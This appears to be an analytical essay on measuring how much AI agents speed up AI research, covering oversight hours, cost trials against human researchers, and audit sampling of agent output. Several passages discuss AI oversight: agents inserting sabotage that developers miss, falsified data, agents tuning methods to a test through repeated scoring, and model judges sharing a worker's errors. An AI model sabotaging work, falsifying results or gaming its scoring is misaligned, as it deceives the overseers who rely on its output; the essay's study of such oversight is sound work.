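Companies publish intervention rates more readily than oversight hours. OpenAI reports that people intervened in over half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. But an intervention can be a one-line reminder or an afternoon of debugging, so *r* can't be calculated from the rate alone.

Anthropic reports that its staff have been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less often for a year, even on the most complex tasks. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. The Claude judge counted a session as a success only if the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. If a researcher corrects an agent once and then gets a good result, OpenAI can count the session as a success with an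 intervention, but it would not count as a success under Anthropic's definition. The 76 per cent is therefore closer to a rate of unaided success and can't be compared with OpenAI's figures.

A falling correction rate is good news only if people are still paying attention:

*correction rate = share of tasks with an error × share of those errors that people notice and correct*

Suppose agents make an error in 40 per cent of tasks throughout the year. If people catch three-quarters of the errors in January and a quarter in December, the share of tasks they correct falls from 30 to 10 per cent, although the agents have not improved. A judge that relies on users' corrections would report more successes in December.

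Some of the fall in Anthropic's correction rates is surely due to better work, because its models also got much better at tasks with fixed scoring. In a standard test of making training code run faster, the average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. But nobody can tell from the correction rates alone how much of the fall is due to better work rather than less checking.

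There is good reason to suspect that people are checking less. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers reviewing finished work mostly skimmed it and took passing tests as a sign that the code was correct. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated requests for approval can lead people to approve them reflexively. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to notice sabotage that an agent had inserted. Even with explicit warnings, 56 per cent accepted malicious code. An hour of oversight can therefore involve anything from careful checking to automatic approval.

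Anthropic tested an automated reviewer on past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This is useful because all of those bugs had passed the checks in place at the time, but the reviewer would still have missed the other two-thirds.

### Data on the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI R&D needs and how much it gets. Output per oversight hour can rise while this gap widens, for example if agents produce twice as much work that needs checking but people spend no more time checking it. Three of the metrics they propose could help a company detect this.

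| Metric | What it would reveal | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher time allocation | How many hours go to instructing agents and checking their work | Time-tracking software that classifies activity on researchers' screens |
| Errors that escape review | How often work with different levels of review turns out to be faulty | Records of each sampled output's review, defects, their severity and when people found them |
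| Capital share of spending | Whether a company is spending relatively more on computing and less on people | R&D accounts that separate computing from labour and other costs |

The hours of human oversight in this ratio would come from data on how researchers spend their time. Chan and colleagues suggest separate categories for directing agents, reviewing their output and debugging it, and reporting the mean and median share of time across researchers. Time-tracking software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and it couldn't measure how hard somebody was concentrating. Researchers may also object to being watched, so a company might do better to track volunteers for a few weeks at a time.

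Errors that escape review are the most informative of the three and the hardest to measure. Chan and colleagues propose randomly sampling code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of monitored training runs, and recording whether people found each defect during review, before the work went into use or afterwards. Most people can agree on what counts as a defect in code, but they may not agree on what counts as one in a research finding.

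In these records, closely reviewed outputs could have more defects than others even if review works well, because people review risky work more carefully. Randomly choosing which outputs get the closest review would solve this. Defects also take time to surface, so last month's work will look cleaner than last year's unless the company counts only the defects found within the same length of time after the work was finished.

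Capital share is the easiest to calculate, because companies already keep the accounts, but it is only loosely related to oversight. Suppose a company spends $900 million on computing for research and $100 million on researchers, with no other costs. Its capital share is 90 per cent. If it triples its computing budget to train bigger models, the share rises to 96 per cent, although agents may be doing no more of the research. Chan and colleagues suggest also tracking what the computing is used for, which would separate running agents from training models. But the figure still wouldn't show whether anyone checked the agents' work.

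### When neglect wins

Suppose two teams each have agents produce 100 outputs and use all of them. Team A spends 50 hours on oversight, and 90 of its outputs are sound. Team B spends 10 hours, and 60 are sound. A sound output adds one unit of value, and an unsound one subtracts two, perhaps because other experiments rely on it before anyone notices the mistake.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
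| Oversight hours | 50 | 10 |
| Sound outputs | 90 | 60 |
| Unsound outputs | 10 | 40 |
| Sound outputs per oversight hour | 1.8 | 6 |
| Net value | 70 | −20 |

B's agents have done more harm than good, yet B looks more than three times as productive as A. If neither team checked which outputs were sound, both would count 100 outputs, and B would appear five times as productive.

If these were two ways of running the same team, switching from B's approach to A's would take 40 more hours of oversight, add 30 sound outputs and prevent 30 unsound ones. The net gain would be 90 units, or 2.25 per hour. Counting only the sound outputs would give 0.75 per hour and make the extra oversight look like a poor use of time. The extra hours are worthwhile unless people could produce more than 2.25 units per hour by doing something else.

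Light oversight is sometimes the better choice, though. If each unsound output subtracts only half a unit of value, B nets 40 units in 10 hours and A nets 85 in 50. B could then spend its other 40 hours overseeing four more batches and net 200 units, provided that there was enough useful work and computing was cheap. B's net value per hour stays ahead of A's until each unsound output subtracts about 1.1 units. The loss may be smaller than that for quick, throwaway charts, but it almost certainly isn't for data filters used in a large training run.

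### What to report beside the ratio

A company that publishes output per oversight hour should also publish the number of outputs, the total hours and the share of outputs that were sound. It needs to audit a sample of outputs to estimate that share, because it knows least about the quality of the outputs nobody looked at. It should also estimate how much harm an unsound output does in each type of work. With those figures, readers can calculate the net value and see whether a rising ratio came from better agents or from less checking.

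The hours should include any time people later spend repairing the agents' work. The company should also report the cost of any agents that check other agents, because otherwise it could raise the ratio by replacing human reviewers with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. It should compare similar tasks over time, since the ratio will also rise if people give agents easier work.

Comparing agents at the same level of quality would make it much less rewarding to neglect oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of the first system's work and 29.6 per cent of the second's. The first system needed about a third more review, a difference that could not be seen from its accuracy or a count of its outputs.

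AI companies could choose a standard, such as 90 per cent of outputs being sound, and report how many hours of human oversight they need to meet it. Team A needs 50 hours per 100 outputs. Team B doesn't know its figure, because it has never met the standard.

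## Trials of agents working alone, priced against human researchers

A company can avoid estimating saved time by having agents and people work separately toward the same goal. It chooses a goal with a measurable score, such as how fast a program trains a small model, and compares what each side spends on labour, model calls and computing to achieve the same improvement. Such comparisons are directly relevant to Anthropic's safety threshold for replacing all its research staff at a cost within a factor of five. But they require a figure for what the human work cost, and in nearly every trial so far that figure has been less reliable than the one for the agents.

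### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed summarising such a trial by its expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is ahead at smaller budgets, and the human overtakes it at larger ones. In two earlier benchmarks that METR cites, agents did better than people at low budgets but fell behind at high ones.

METR explains why agents fall behind people at larger budgets by comparing research to picking apples. An agent with a short reach quickly strips the low branches, and a second agent with the same reach finds them bare, while people can still reach higher ones. Ten $1,000 runs of an agent can therefore lose to people with $10,000, even if one run beats people with $1,000. It also follows that an agent's horizon is shorter on a problem that other agents have already worked on.

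METR measured horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Such contests are useful, as METR (2026) argued in April, because the task resembles real AI research and the record of past contributions gives a rough idea of the human effort involved. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two through 82 successive improvements. One of their inventions, Muon, a method for adjusting a model during training, is now widely used.

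### What a 1 per cent speedup costs people

METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They recalled spending 142 hours on these records, which gave a combined speedup of 9.8 per cent, or about 14 hours for each 1 per cent. An LLM judge that read the code and discussion behind each record estimated 10 hours for each 1 per cent. On the six records from the interviews, the judge's total was about 37 per cent below the contributors' own, so METR multiplied the judge's estimates by 1.58 and got 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. By the same method, the whole contest took about 1,650 hours, worth roughly $250,000.

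The correction is based on only six records, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62. With that uncertainty alone, the cost of a 1 per cent speedup could be anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900.

The true cost is probably higher than METR's figure, because much of the contributors' effort doesn't show in the code. Both said that most of their time went on ideas that failed. For one record, a contributor reported 40 hours of reading and experiments, but the judge estimated only about seven from the small change that resulted. One contributor also reported about 500 hours of thinking and chatting about ideas over the year, which METR left out. Spread over that contributor's 18 records, those 500 hours would add about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. The 500 hours may be a loose guess, though, because METR's main text describes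 such time as several days.

METR also left out the contributors' computing costs, but this makes little difference. One contributor spent about $3,000 on computing over 18 records, or less than $170 per record.

### What the agents found for $10,000

METR ran six models once each, starting from the contest's 78th record, set in March 2026. Each agent had 32 GPUs, five days and up to $10,000 for computing and model calls. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found nothing that survived retesting, so their horizons were $0. The other four models, among them GPT-5.2, had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5 per cent and 1 per cent faster, respectively. METR also calculated their horizons for a lower and a higher human cost.

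| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Dividing a horizon by the human cost gives the speedup at which the agent and human researchers were level. For Opus 4.8, the middle row gives 1.32 per cent after $3,300. The bottom row gives 1.44 per cent, which must be the run's final speedup because $14,400 is more than its budget. The last two-thirds of the money therefore added about 0.12 percentage points, which human researchers would have found for about $300.

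This also explains why METR doubts that a cheaper set-up would lengthen the horizons much. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents had all 32 GPUs available throughout. But even if the agent's work had been free, people could have matched its 1.44 per cent for $3,600, so the horizon could not have exceeded $3,600. The assumed human cost matters far more, since reducing it from $2,500 to $1,000 shortens Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 27 and puts GPT-5.5 ahead.

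METR concludes that agents working alone had minimal effect on the contest. Their horizons were tiny compared with $250,000 of human effort, and their gains were worth one or two human contributions, even before allowing for the share that the contest's maintainer would have rejected. That conclusion was fair for the models tested but is now out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out that METR had not tested the newest models of the time, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, and developers have since released stronger ones.

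A company should stop paying the agent well before the horizon. Suppose an agent finds a 0.8 per cent speedup with its first $500, and after that finds less per dollar than people do. If people would have charged $2,000 for the same speedup, the company saves $1,500 by using the agent first and then switching to people. METR calls this the cost saving. It is a closer measure of the agent's value than the horizon, but METR finds it harder to estimate and gives no figure for NanoGPT.

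### TasteVal and the missing crossing point

METR expected that agents would eventually stop falling behind human researchers, after which an expenditure horizon would no longer exist. A trial from October 2026 suggests that agents may have reached that point on some kinds of task. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models and 24 experts on eight unpublished research tasks in areas such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. The experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Every attempt had 40 hours on one H100 GPU and 120 hours in total. The experts and models only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while an agent running Opus 4.8 wrote and ran all the code.

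For each task, Jaffe and Sherburn took the best expert attempt and compared how much computing the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), although it refused to do one of the eight tasks. Its runs cost $282 on average, including computing and the agent that wrote the code. The experts' runs cost $9,123 on average, mostly for pay at $119 an hour. Opus 5.5 therefore beat the human baseline on average for about a thirtieth of the cost, and there was no sign of a budget at which people became the better choice. The experts might still have overtaken it with more time and computing, but the trial did not test this.

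The price gap is even wider than these averages imply. A buyer can't know in advance which expert will do best, so they would have to pay for every attempt to get the best one. With 24 experts and eight tasks, that is three attempts per task if each expert made one, or about $27,000. The model's 2.3 is an average over all its runs, so a buyer could expect about that efficiency from a single $282 run.

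Agents' efficiency at matching people's results is improving much faster than their ability to surpass them. Since December 2025, the computing efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months, while their final scores, measured as a multiple of the experts' improvement over a weak starting solution, have doubled only every 14.6 months. The slower trend matters more to a company that wants a result nobody has achieved yet.

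All eight tasks came with a quick and accurate score, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four of them so that the model no longer saw how its work would be scored. Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of experts who could still see their scores. With only four tasks, this drop could be due to chance, but it is large enough to matter if real.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. A model classified 540 of the AI systems' final solutions and found no components that were missing from the published literature. The experts' solutions contained none either. Combining known methods well may be enough to succeed at these tasks. If so, the tasks can't show whether agents would lag behind people when a new idea is necessary.

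Opus 5 thus roughly matched the best experts on four research tasks. Yet when it came out in July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described it as not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. Both can be true, because Anthropic's staff also have to decide which questions are worth turning into tasks.

### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

Anthropic's trials on safety research offer a weaker human comparison than Jaffe and Sherburn's study, whose experts worked under the same limits as the models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The score is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up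 no better than its weak teacher, and 100 per cent if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers.

In this study, two of the researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods and closed 23 per cent of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then closed 97 per cent of it within five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours at $22 an hour, including computing, which came to about $18,000.

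Anthropic gives no price for the human week. If both researchers worked eight hours a day for seven days, at METR's rate of $150 an hour, their time was worth $16,800. The researchers and the agents would then have cost about the same, with very different results. But the agents had the advantage of starting from the researchers' code for the existing methods, and they could also submit solutions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them partly tune their methods to the test. Nobody paid the researchers to continue for another five days, so we have a human result at only one level of spending.

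People also contributed to the agents' result by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and recovered a little less than three times the human result, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). That is at most 69 per cent, so a few lines of human guidance may have added nearly 30 percentage points.

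The agents found their best method on chat data. With some retuning, it recovered 94 per cent of the gap on mathematics and 47 per cent on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they used the method poorly on the larger model. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but the one Wen and colleagues describe had recovered 78 per cent of the original gap, not 97 per cent. So far, the $18,000 has bought a good method for one pair of small models, and the cost of finding one that improves Claude is still unknown.

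### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a second study, followed in August. Agents worked on reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and making things up, and were scored on public benchmarks. Five agents running Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and most groups tried between 150 and 220 methods. For seven of the problems, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety also had up to eight hours each to propose a method.

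The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model calls, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $128, compared with up to $1,200 for a single human proposal. The $128 excludes the cost of the GPUs and of a literature survey that other agents had already prepared.

Chen and colleagues rightly decline to treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers never saw how their ideas scored, so they couldn't fix them, whereas the agents improved theirs over many rounds. On one problem every human proposal scored zero, so the agents won with their first acceptable method. Picking the best of about 150 scores also favours the agents. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the top-scoring one would appear about 8 points better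 than it was.

Comparing averages would exaggerate the difference further. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, while the average human proposal closed 20 per cent. But the agents' best method did only about 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues also tested the agents on a much larger model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of the ten behaviours. The released Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's training, had closed 72 per cent. This is better evidence of transfer than the April study, even though Sonnet 5 optimised for that same audit and Anthropic's training has to cover far more than ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues don't give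 the cost of the agent's work or of Anthropic's training, so we can't tell how much cheaper the agent was.

### Making training code faster

Anthropic's training-speed test shows the most dramatic gains, with the speedup Claude achieved rising from about 3x to about 52x in under a year. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

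The gains on NanoGPT were much smaller, with even Opus 4.8 making training only 1.5 per cent faster, mostly because of the starting code. Contributors had already made the NanoGPT code about 33 times faster before METR's agents saw it, while Anthropic's test starts with code that has plenty of room for improvement. Early improvements to NanoGPT also cost people less. The first 18 records or so cost only about $200 per 1 per cent speedup, largely because they borrowed techniques that other researchers had already paid to develop. Anthropic warns against reading the 52x as a real training speedup and recommends using the test only to compare models with each other and with the human result.

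The test can't yield an expenditure horizon either, because Anthropic has published neither the agents' costs nor a human result beyond 4x. If each further doubling took a person as long as each of the first two, reaching 52x would take 11 to 23 hours and cost about $1,700 to $3,400 at METR's rate. Later doublings are usually harder, so these estimates are probably too low, perhaps by a lot.

RSI Arena, in which agents turned a base model into an assistant, has the same limitation. Huang and colleagues compared the agents' assistants with one that Nvidia had made from the same model. Across 12 benchmarks, the best agent, running GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76 per cent of the difference from Nvidia's version. Its model calls cost $288, but the cost of Nvidia's version is unknown, so we can't tell whether the agent was better value.

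### Costs missing from the comparison

The costs reported in these trials include the agents' computing but mostly omit the human work that made the trials possible. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each task took 30 hours to design and build. At the experts' pay, that is $3,570, more than 12 times the cost of an Opus 5.5 run. A benchmark spreads this cost over hundreds of attempts, but a company may need the answer to a research question only once. If its own researchers could work from a rough description while agents needed the fully built task, using an agent would cost about $3,850 and using a researcher $9,123, making the agent cheaper by a factor of 2.4 instead of 32.

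Supervision can also cost more than the agent. Safdar and Saadeldin may have spent 50 to 100 hours watching their image-recognition project, which would cost $7,500 to $15,000 at $150 an hour. The project's 2,400 GPU-hours would cost $6,000 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn pay for an H100. A budget that counted only computing and model calls would leave out more than half the cost.

Another problem is that the trials count failed attempts differently. METR's estimate includes the cost of every experiment its NanoGPT agents ran, even the useless ones, but leaves out people who entered the contest and never set a record, so it understates the human cost. The weak-to-strong study instead understates the agents' cost, because its $18,000 total excludes the many development runs Wen and colleagues made beforehand to find out how to organise the agents. A fair comparison would include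 the cost of everything each side tried on the way to the result.

Even a complete price applies only to work like that in the trial. Anthropic says it chose the weak-to-strong problem because it was unusually well suited to automation, with a single objective score. People chose the goal in all these trials. If an agent does such a task for 1/32 of the price of a human researcher, that doesn't make it worth 32 researcher-equivalents, because 32 more runs may mostly find the same solution, and much research has no score to aim for.

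None of the trials measures a human and an agent working as a team, which is how most researchers now use AI. TasteVal comes closest, since its experts had an agent to write their code but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Chen and colleagues tried a more limited kind of teamwork by starting 30 runs from a researcher's idea. These runs did no better than 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction. But the researchers had no further say once the runs began, whereas Safdar and Saadeldin redirected an agent when it got stuck.

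METR thinks a team using AI sensibly should do better at every budget than people or agents alone, but it notes that this isn't guaranteed, since AI slowed people down in its 2025 trial. A company could test this by giving some researchers $10,000 each to divide between their own time and agents, and comparing their results with those of agents working alone on the same budget. The difference would show what the researchers still add, so the company could do without a third group working without AI, which would be the hardest to recruit.

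## Valuing agent work that nobody reviews closely

The trials that compared the costs of agents and human researchers used a score to decide whether the agent had succeeded. Most agent work inside an AI company has no score, and as people run more agents, much of it also goes without close review. Anyone estimating how much agents speed up research has to decide how much value to give this unreviewed work. Counting all of it would favour the company that checks least, but excluding it would leave out results that colleagues may have put to good use.

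### Correct, used, or neither

It helps to ask separately whether an output is correct, whether anybody used it, and whether it changed what the lab did next. For the near-duplicates experiment, the answer to each question could be yes or no.

| Agent's finding | Correct? | Used? | What the lab does next | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter helps | Yes | Yes | Filters the data for its next model | Positive, perhaps large |
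| The filter helps | Yes | Yes | Filters the data, as it had already decided to | About zero |
| The filter helps | Yes | No | Nothing | Minus the cost of the experiment |
| The filter helps | No | Yes | Filters the data and trains a worse model | Negative |
| The filter doesn't help | Yes | Yes | Cancels a larger test | Positive |
| The filter doesn't help | No | Yes | Drops a good idea | Negative, and hard to notice |

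A correct negative result can be worth much more than it cost. The experiment uses 48 GPU-hours, or $120 at $2.50 an hour. If the lab was about to spend $20,000 testing the same filter on a bigger model, a correct report that the filter doesn't help saves nearly all of that money.

A false positive result wastes more time as more people rely on it. Suppose the agent wrongly reports that the filter helps, and three researchers each spend two days on experiments with the filtered data. The lab has lost six days of their work, but an estimate of time saved would still include the eight hours a person would have needed for the original experiment.

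Somebody who builds on a false positive may discover the mistake. But if a bug in the agent's code hides a real improvement, the lab drops the idea and has no reason to look at it again. Records of errors that people found later will therefore undercount false negatives.

### Correcting a judge with an audit sample

People can't check everything, but an LLM judge can at least read everything. A company can then correct the judge's verdicts with an audit sample, a random selection of outputs that people check thoroughly:

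*estimated sound rate = judge's average over all outputs + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) in the sample*

A verdict is 1 if the output is sound and 0 if it is not. Survey statisticians call this method a difference estimator. It is used in two-phase sampling, where a measurement that takes little effort covers every item and one that takes more effort covers a random sample. Machine-learning researchers have developed the same idea under the name prediction-powered inference.

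Suppose a judge passes 80 per cent of 10,000 outputs. In a random sample of 200, people reject 40 that the judge passed and accept 4 that it rejected. The judge therefore passed a net 36 too many, or 18 per cent of the sample, so the corrected pass rate is 62 per cent. The 95 per cent margin of error is about 6 points.

The correction removes the judge's average error whatever caused it, but the precision of the result depends on how good the judge is. This judge improves precision only slightly. If the 200 human verdicts alone had given 62 per cent, the margin would have been 6.7 points, and auditing about 50 more outputs would have helped as much as using the judge. If people had disagreed with the judge on only 10 of the 200 outputs, the margin would shrink to about 3 points, and matching that without a judge would take more than 700 audits. A judge whose verdicts had nothing to do with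 the human ones would widen the margin to 8.7 points, and the company would do better to ignore it.

The sample also has to be random. METR corrected its judge's estimates of human effort on the NanoGPT speedrun using six records, all set by two prolific contributors and chosen to represent different kinds of improvement. The margin of error accounts for the small number of records, but not for the possibility that other contributors work differently.

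### What the auditors miss

The formula assumes the human verdict is correct. Chan and colleagues warn that existing checks may be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones, and that "human review" can mean anything from a glance to a detailed audit. Planting errors in some of the outputs is one way to measure how much auditors miss. Chan and colleagues propose a related test, in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments in a copy of the company's research environment and records how often the company's oversight catches the attempts.

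Auditors judged 38 per cent of outputs unsound. If they find 80 per cent of planted errors, the true share of unsound outputs would be about 47 per cent, and the sound share would fall from 62 to about 53 per cent. This assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones and that the auditors raise no false alarms.

Auditors also need to judge the work by a demanding standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, even though two lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. High benchmark scores are therefore not a reason to skip the audit.

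The same 200 audits can also establish what happened to each output. The results might look like this.

| | Used | Not used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60 | 64 | 124 |
| Unsound | 15 | 61 | 76 |
| Total | 75 | 125 | 200 |

Only 30 per cent of the outputs were both sound and used. Multiplying the sound rate by the share used would have given 23 per cent, which is too low because people in this example had avoided many of the bad outputs. In another lab this estimate could be too high, if the most exciting results are also the most likely to be wrong. Auditors should also ask the people who used an output what they would have done without it. If only 20 of the 60 changed a decision, the agents influenced the lab's direction much less than the use figures imply.

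### Outputs too rare for a random sample

A random sample is a poor way to learn about a few very important outputs. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 outputs are data filters and code changes for a large training run. A sample of 200 contains one of them on average and has about a 37 per cent chance of containing none.

Suppose each of those 50 is worth 100 units if it is sound and does 500 units of damage if it is not, where one unit is the value of an ordinary sound output. If five are unsound, the 50 have a net value of 2,000 units, and if ten are unsound, their net value is −1,000. Five more errors therefore lower the total by 3,000 units, while the 6-point margin of error on all the ordinary outputs amounts to only about 600.

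Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the outputs into groups and auditing each group at its own rate:

*total value = sum over groups of (number of outputs in the group × corrected average value per output)*

Here the company would audit all 50 important outputs and spend the other 150 audits on the rest. The margin of error for ordinary work rises only from about 6 points to 7, and in return the company knows the value of the important outputs. The company has to form the groups in advance, based on what an output can affect, such as the size of the training run that will depend on it. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies list which actions AI systems may take with different levels of human approval. Such a list would be a good starting point for the groups, because the most consequential actions an agent may take without review need the most auditing.

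Some harmful outputs look ordinary. If an agent falsifies data in one task out of 500, there are about 20 such outputs in 10,000, and a random sample of 200 has a two-thirds chance of missing them all. If the sample contains none, the true rate is unlikely to be above 1.5 per cent, but that could still mean as many as 150 outputs. The company can improve its chances of finding them by having a model flag suspicious work, checking everything flagged, and still sampling the unflagged work to see what the model missed.

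### Cheaper substitutes for an audit

Automated review is the most obvious substitute for close human review. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the codebase before it can merge. In Anthropic's test on the bugs behind past incidents, it caught a third of them. If 38 of every 100 outputs are unsound, and the reviewer removes a third of those without rejecting any good work, the share of sound outputs rises from 62 to 71 per cent. The remaining unsound outputs would still be unidentified.

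The reviewer might do better on everyday errors than it did in Anthropic's test, because the bugs in that test had already slipped past skilled engineers. It might also reject good work, and the test couldn't measure how often, because it used bugs known to have caused incidents. The test also involved product code, where a defect eventually causes a visible failure, whereas a wrong conclusion from an experiment may never cause one.

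Replication provides stronger evidence, and agents have made it easier. In CORE-Bench, an AI system gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Anthropic reports that systems' success rate rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. But running the same code again only protects against chance results. If the near-duplicates filter wrongly deletes translations, it will delete them every time. To catch that error, the lab would have to give the question without the code to a second agent, preferably one running on a different model.

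The cost of replicating a result varies enormously. Running a NanoGPT solution 40 times takes about an hour on eight GPUs, or roughly $20 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. METR notes that a company may have to spend millions of dollars on computing before it can tell how a change to a frontier model's training affects the model. Labs therefore use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, but a finding can replicate at small scale and still fail at large scale.

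A company could also check how much merged code is still in place after, for example, three months. This takes almost no effort, but code can survive because nobody ever opens it. A barely useful visualiser that somebody built on a whim may outlast a good training script that researchers improve every week. Counting only the surviving code that ran as part of other people's work would be more informative, but it would still leave out most experiments, because their code never reaches the main codebase.

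How much later work uses a result is closer to what a lab cares about. *TastyBench*, an early-stage research project, measured the quality of published papers by how quickly they gathered citations. Frontier models at the time were bad at predicting this, but the researchers suspected that citations were a flawed measure. A company could count how many later experiments depend on an agent's finding, but it should check the finding first, since a mistake that many experiments relied on would also score highly.

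### Model judges and research taste

Many of these checks use a model to assess other models' work, so it matters whether models can recognise good research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals. Models then had to identify which of two proposals the researchers had preferred.

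The best of the 19 models, Fable 5, chose correctly in 60 per cent of the 92 pairs, and the worst in 41 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the estimate for human researchers was 77 per cent. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the best of 19 models could easily have reached 60 per cent even if all of them were guessing. Fable 5's result probably isn't pure luck, though, because its score rose from 48 per cent as it did more reasoning, and a second version of the test showed a similar improvement.

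Strong general ability doesn't guarantee this kind of judgement. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about as well as guessing, although both were among the best models on general tests of agent ability.

Baig and colleagues identified some of the reasons. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though both they and the researchers had been told not to focus on that. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. After seeing examples of researchers' preferences, some models started guessing based on which techniques a given researcher liked.

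A company can correct some of a model judge's biases with little extra work by running each comparison in both orders and hiding information the judge misuses. But these fixes came from comparing model verdicts with human ones, so a company that had never collected human verdicts would not have known which biases to look for.

The researchers also often disagreed with each other. Before any discussion, their preferences matched only 53 per cent of the time. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement was 68 per cent on judgements they felt strongly confident about, but only 49 per cent across all judgements. The 77 per cent figure comes from keeping only strongly confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least 2 points out of 5. That filter is sensible for building a benchmark but not for an audit. If auditors discard the outputs they feel unsure about,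 the sample is no longer random, and the discarded work may be the least reliable.

The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, plus an hour to discuss them. A commenter on *TASTE* at the online forum LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Both might do better with more time.

Choosing between plans is also harder than checking a finished result, which has data and code to examine. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses something closer to correctness. It uses 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and labelled with the reviewers' scores for soundness. A test of that size can measure a model's accuracy to within about 3 points, compared with 10 for TASTE.

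Models may judge work much better when they know how it turned out. Anthropic took 129 moments from its researchers' coding sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

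The judge was itself Claude, so it might have favoured Claude's suggestions. To check, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been a good one, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. This suggests that the judge doesn't simply favour Claude's ideas, but it could still overrate suggestions that merely sound reasonable, since nobody carried them out.

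### When the judge makes the worker's mistakes

A judge and a worker can share errors because they learned from similar data or are copies of the same model. The judge may also read the worker's account of the experiment. If the account leaves out a failed run, even an unrelated judge will be misled.

A second reviewer is much less useful if it misses the same errors as the first. Two reviewers who each miss two-thirds of errors together miss 44 per cent if their misses are independent, but 67 per cent if they miss the same ones. In the second case, the company may also become more confident in the work without having caught any more errors. TASTE can't show how strongly models share errors with the model whose work they judge, because a single model wrote all the proposals. A company could measure this by having models from different developers judge the same outputs in its audit sample.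 If a judge from the agent's own model family passes more of the outputs that people reject than an outside judge does, without passing more of the good ones, the company should use the outside judge.

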